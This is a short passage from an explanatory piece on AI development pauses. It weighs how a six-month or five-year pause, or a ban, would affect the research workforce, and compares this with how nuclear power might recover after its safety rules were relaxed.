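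AI Impacts expects that investors could return soon after a ban, but that researchers who had changed careers would be harder to recruit and fewer students would have entered the field. One reader of its search for precedents predicted something similar for nuclear power. If governments relaxed the safety rules, the industry would grow slowly at first because it would have to rebuild its workforce and factories before it could begin to catch up. A six-month AI pause would cause few such losses, especially if developers moved their researchers to safety work, as Anthropic did. After a five-year pause, many of the people who knew how to carry out the largest training runs might be working on something else.
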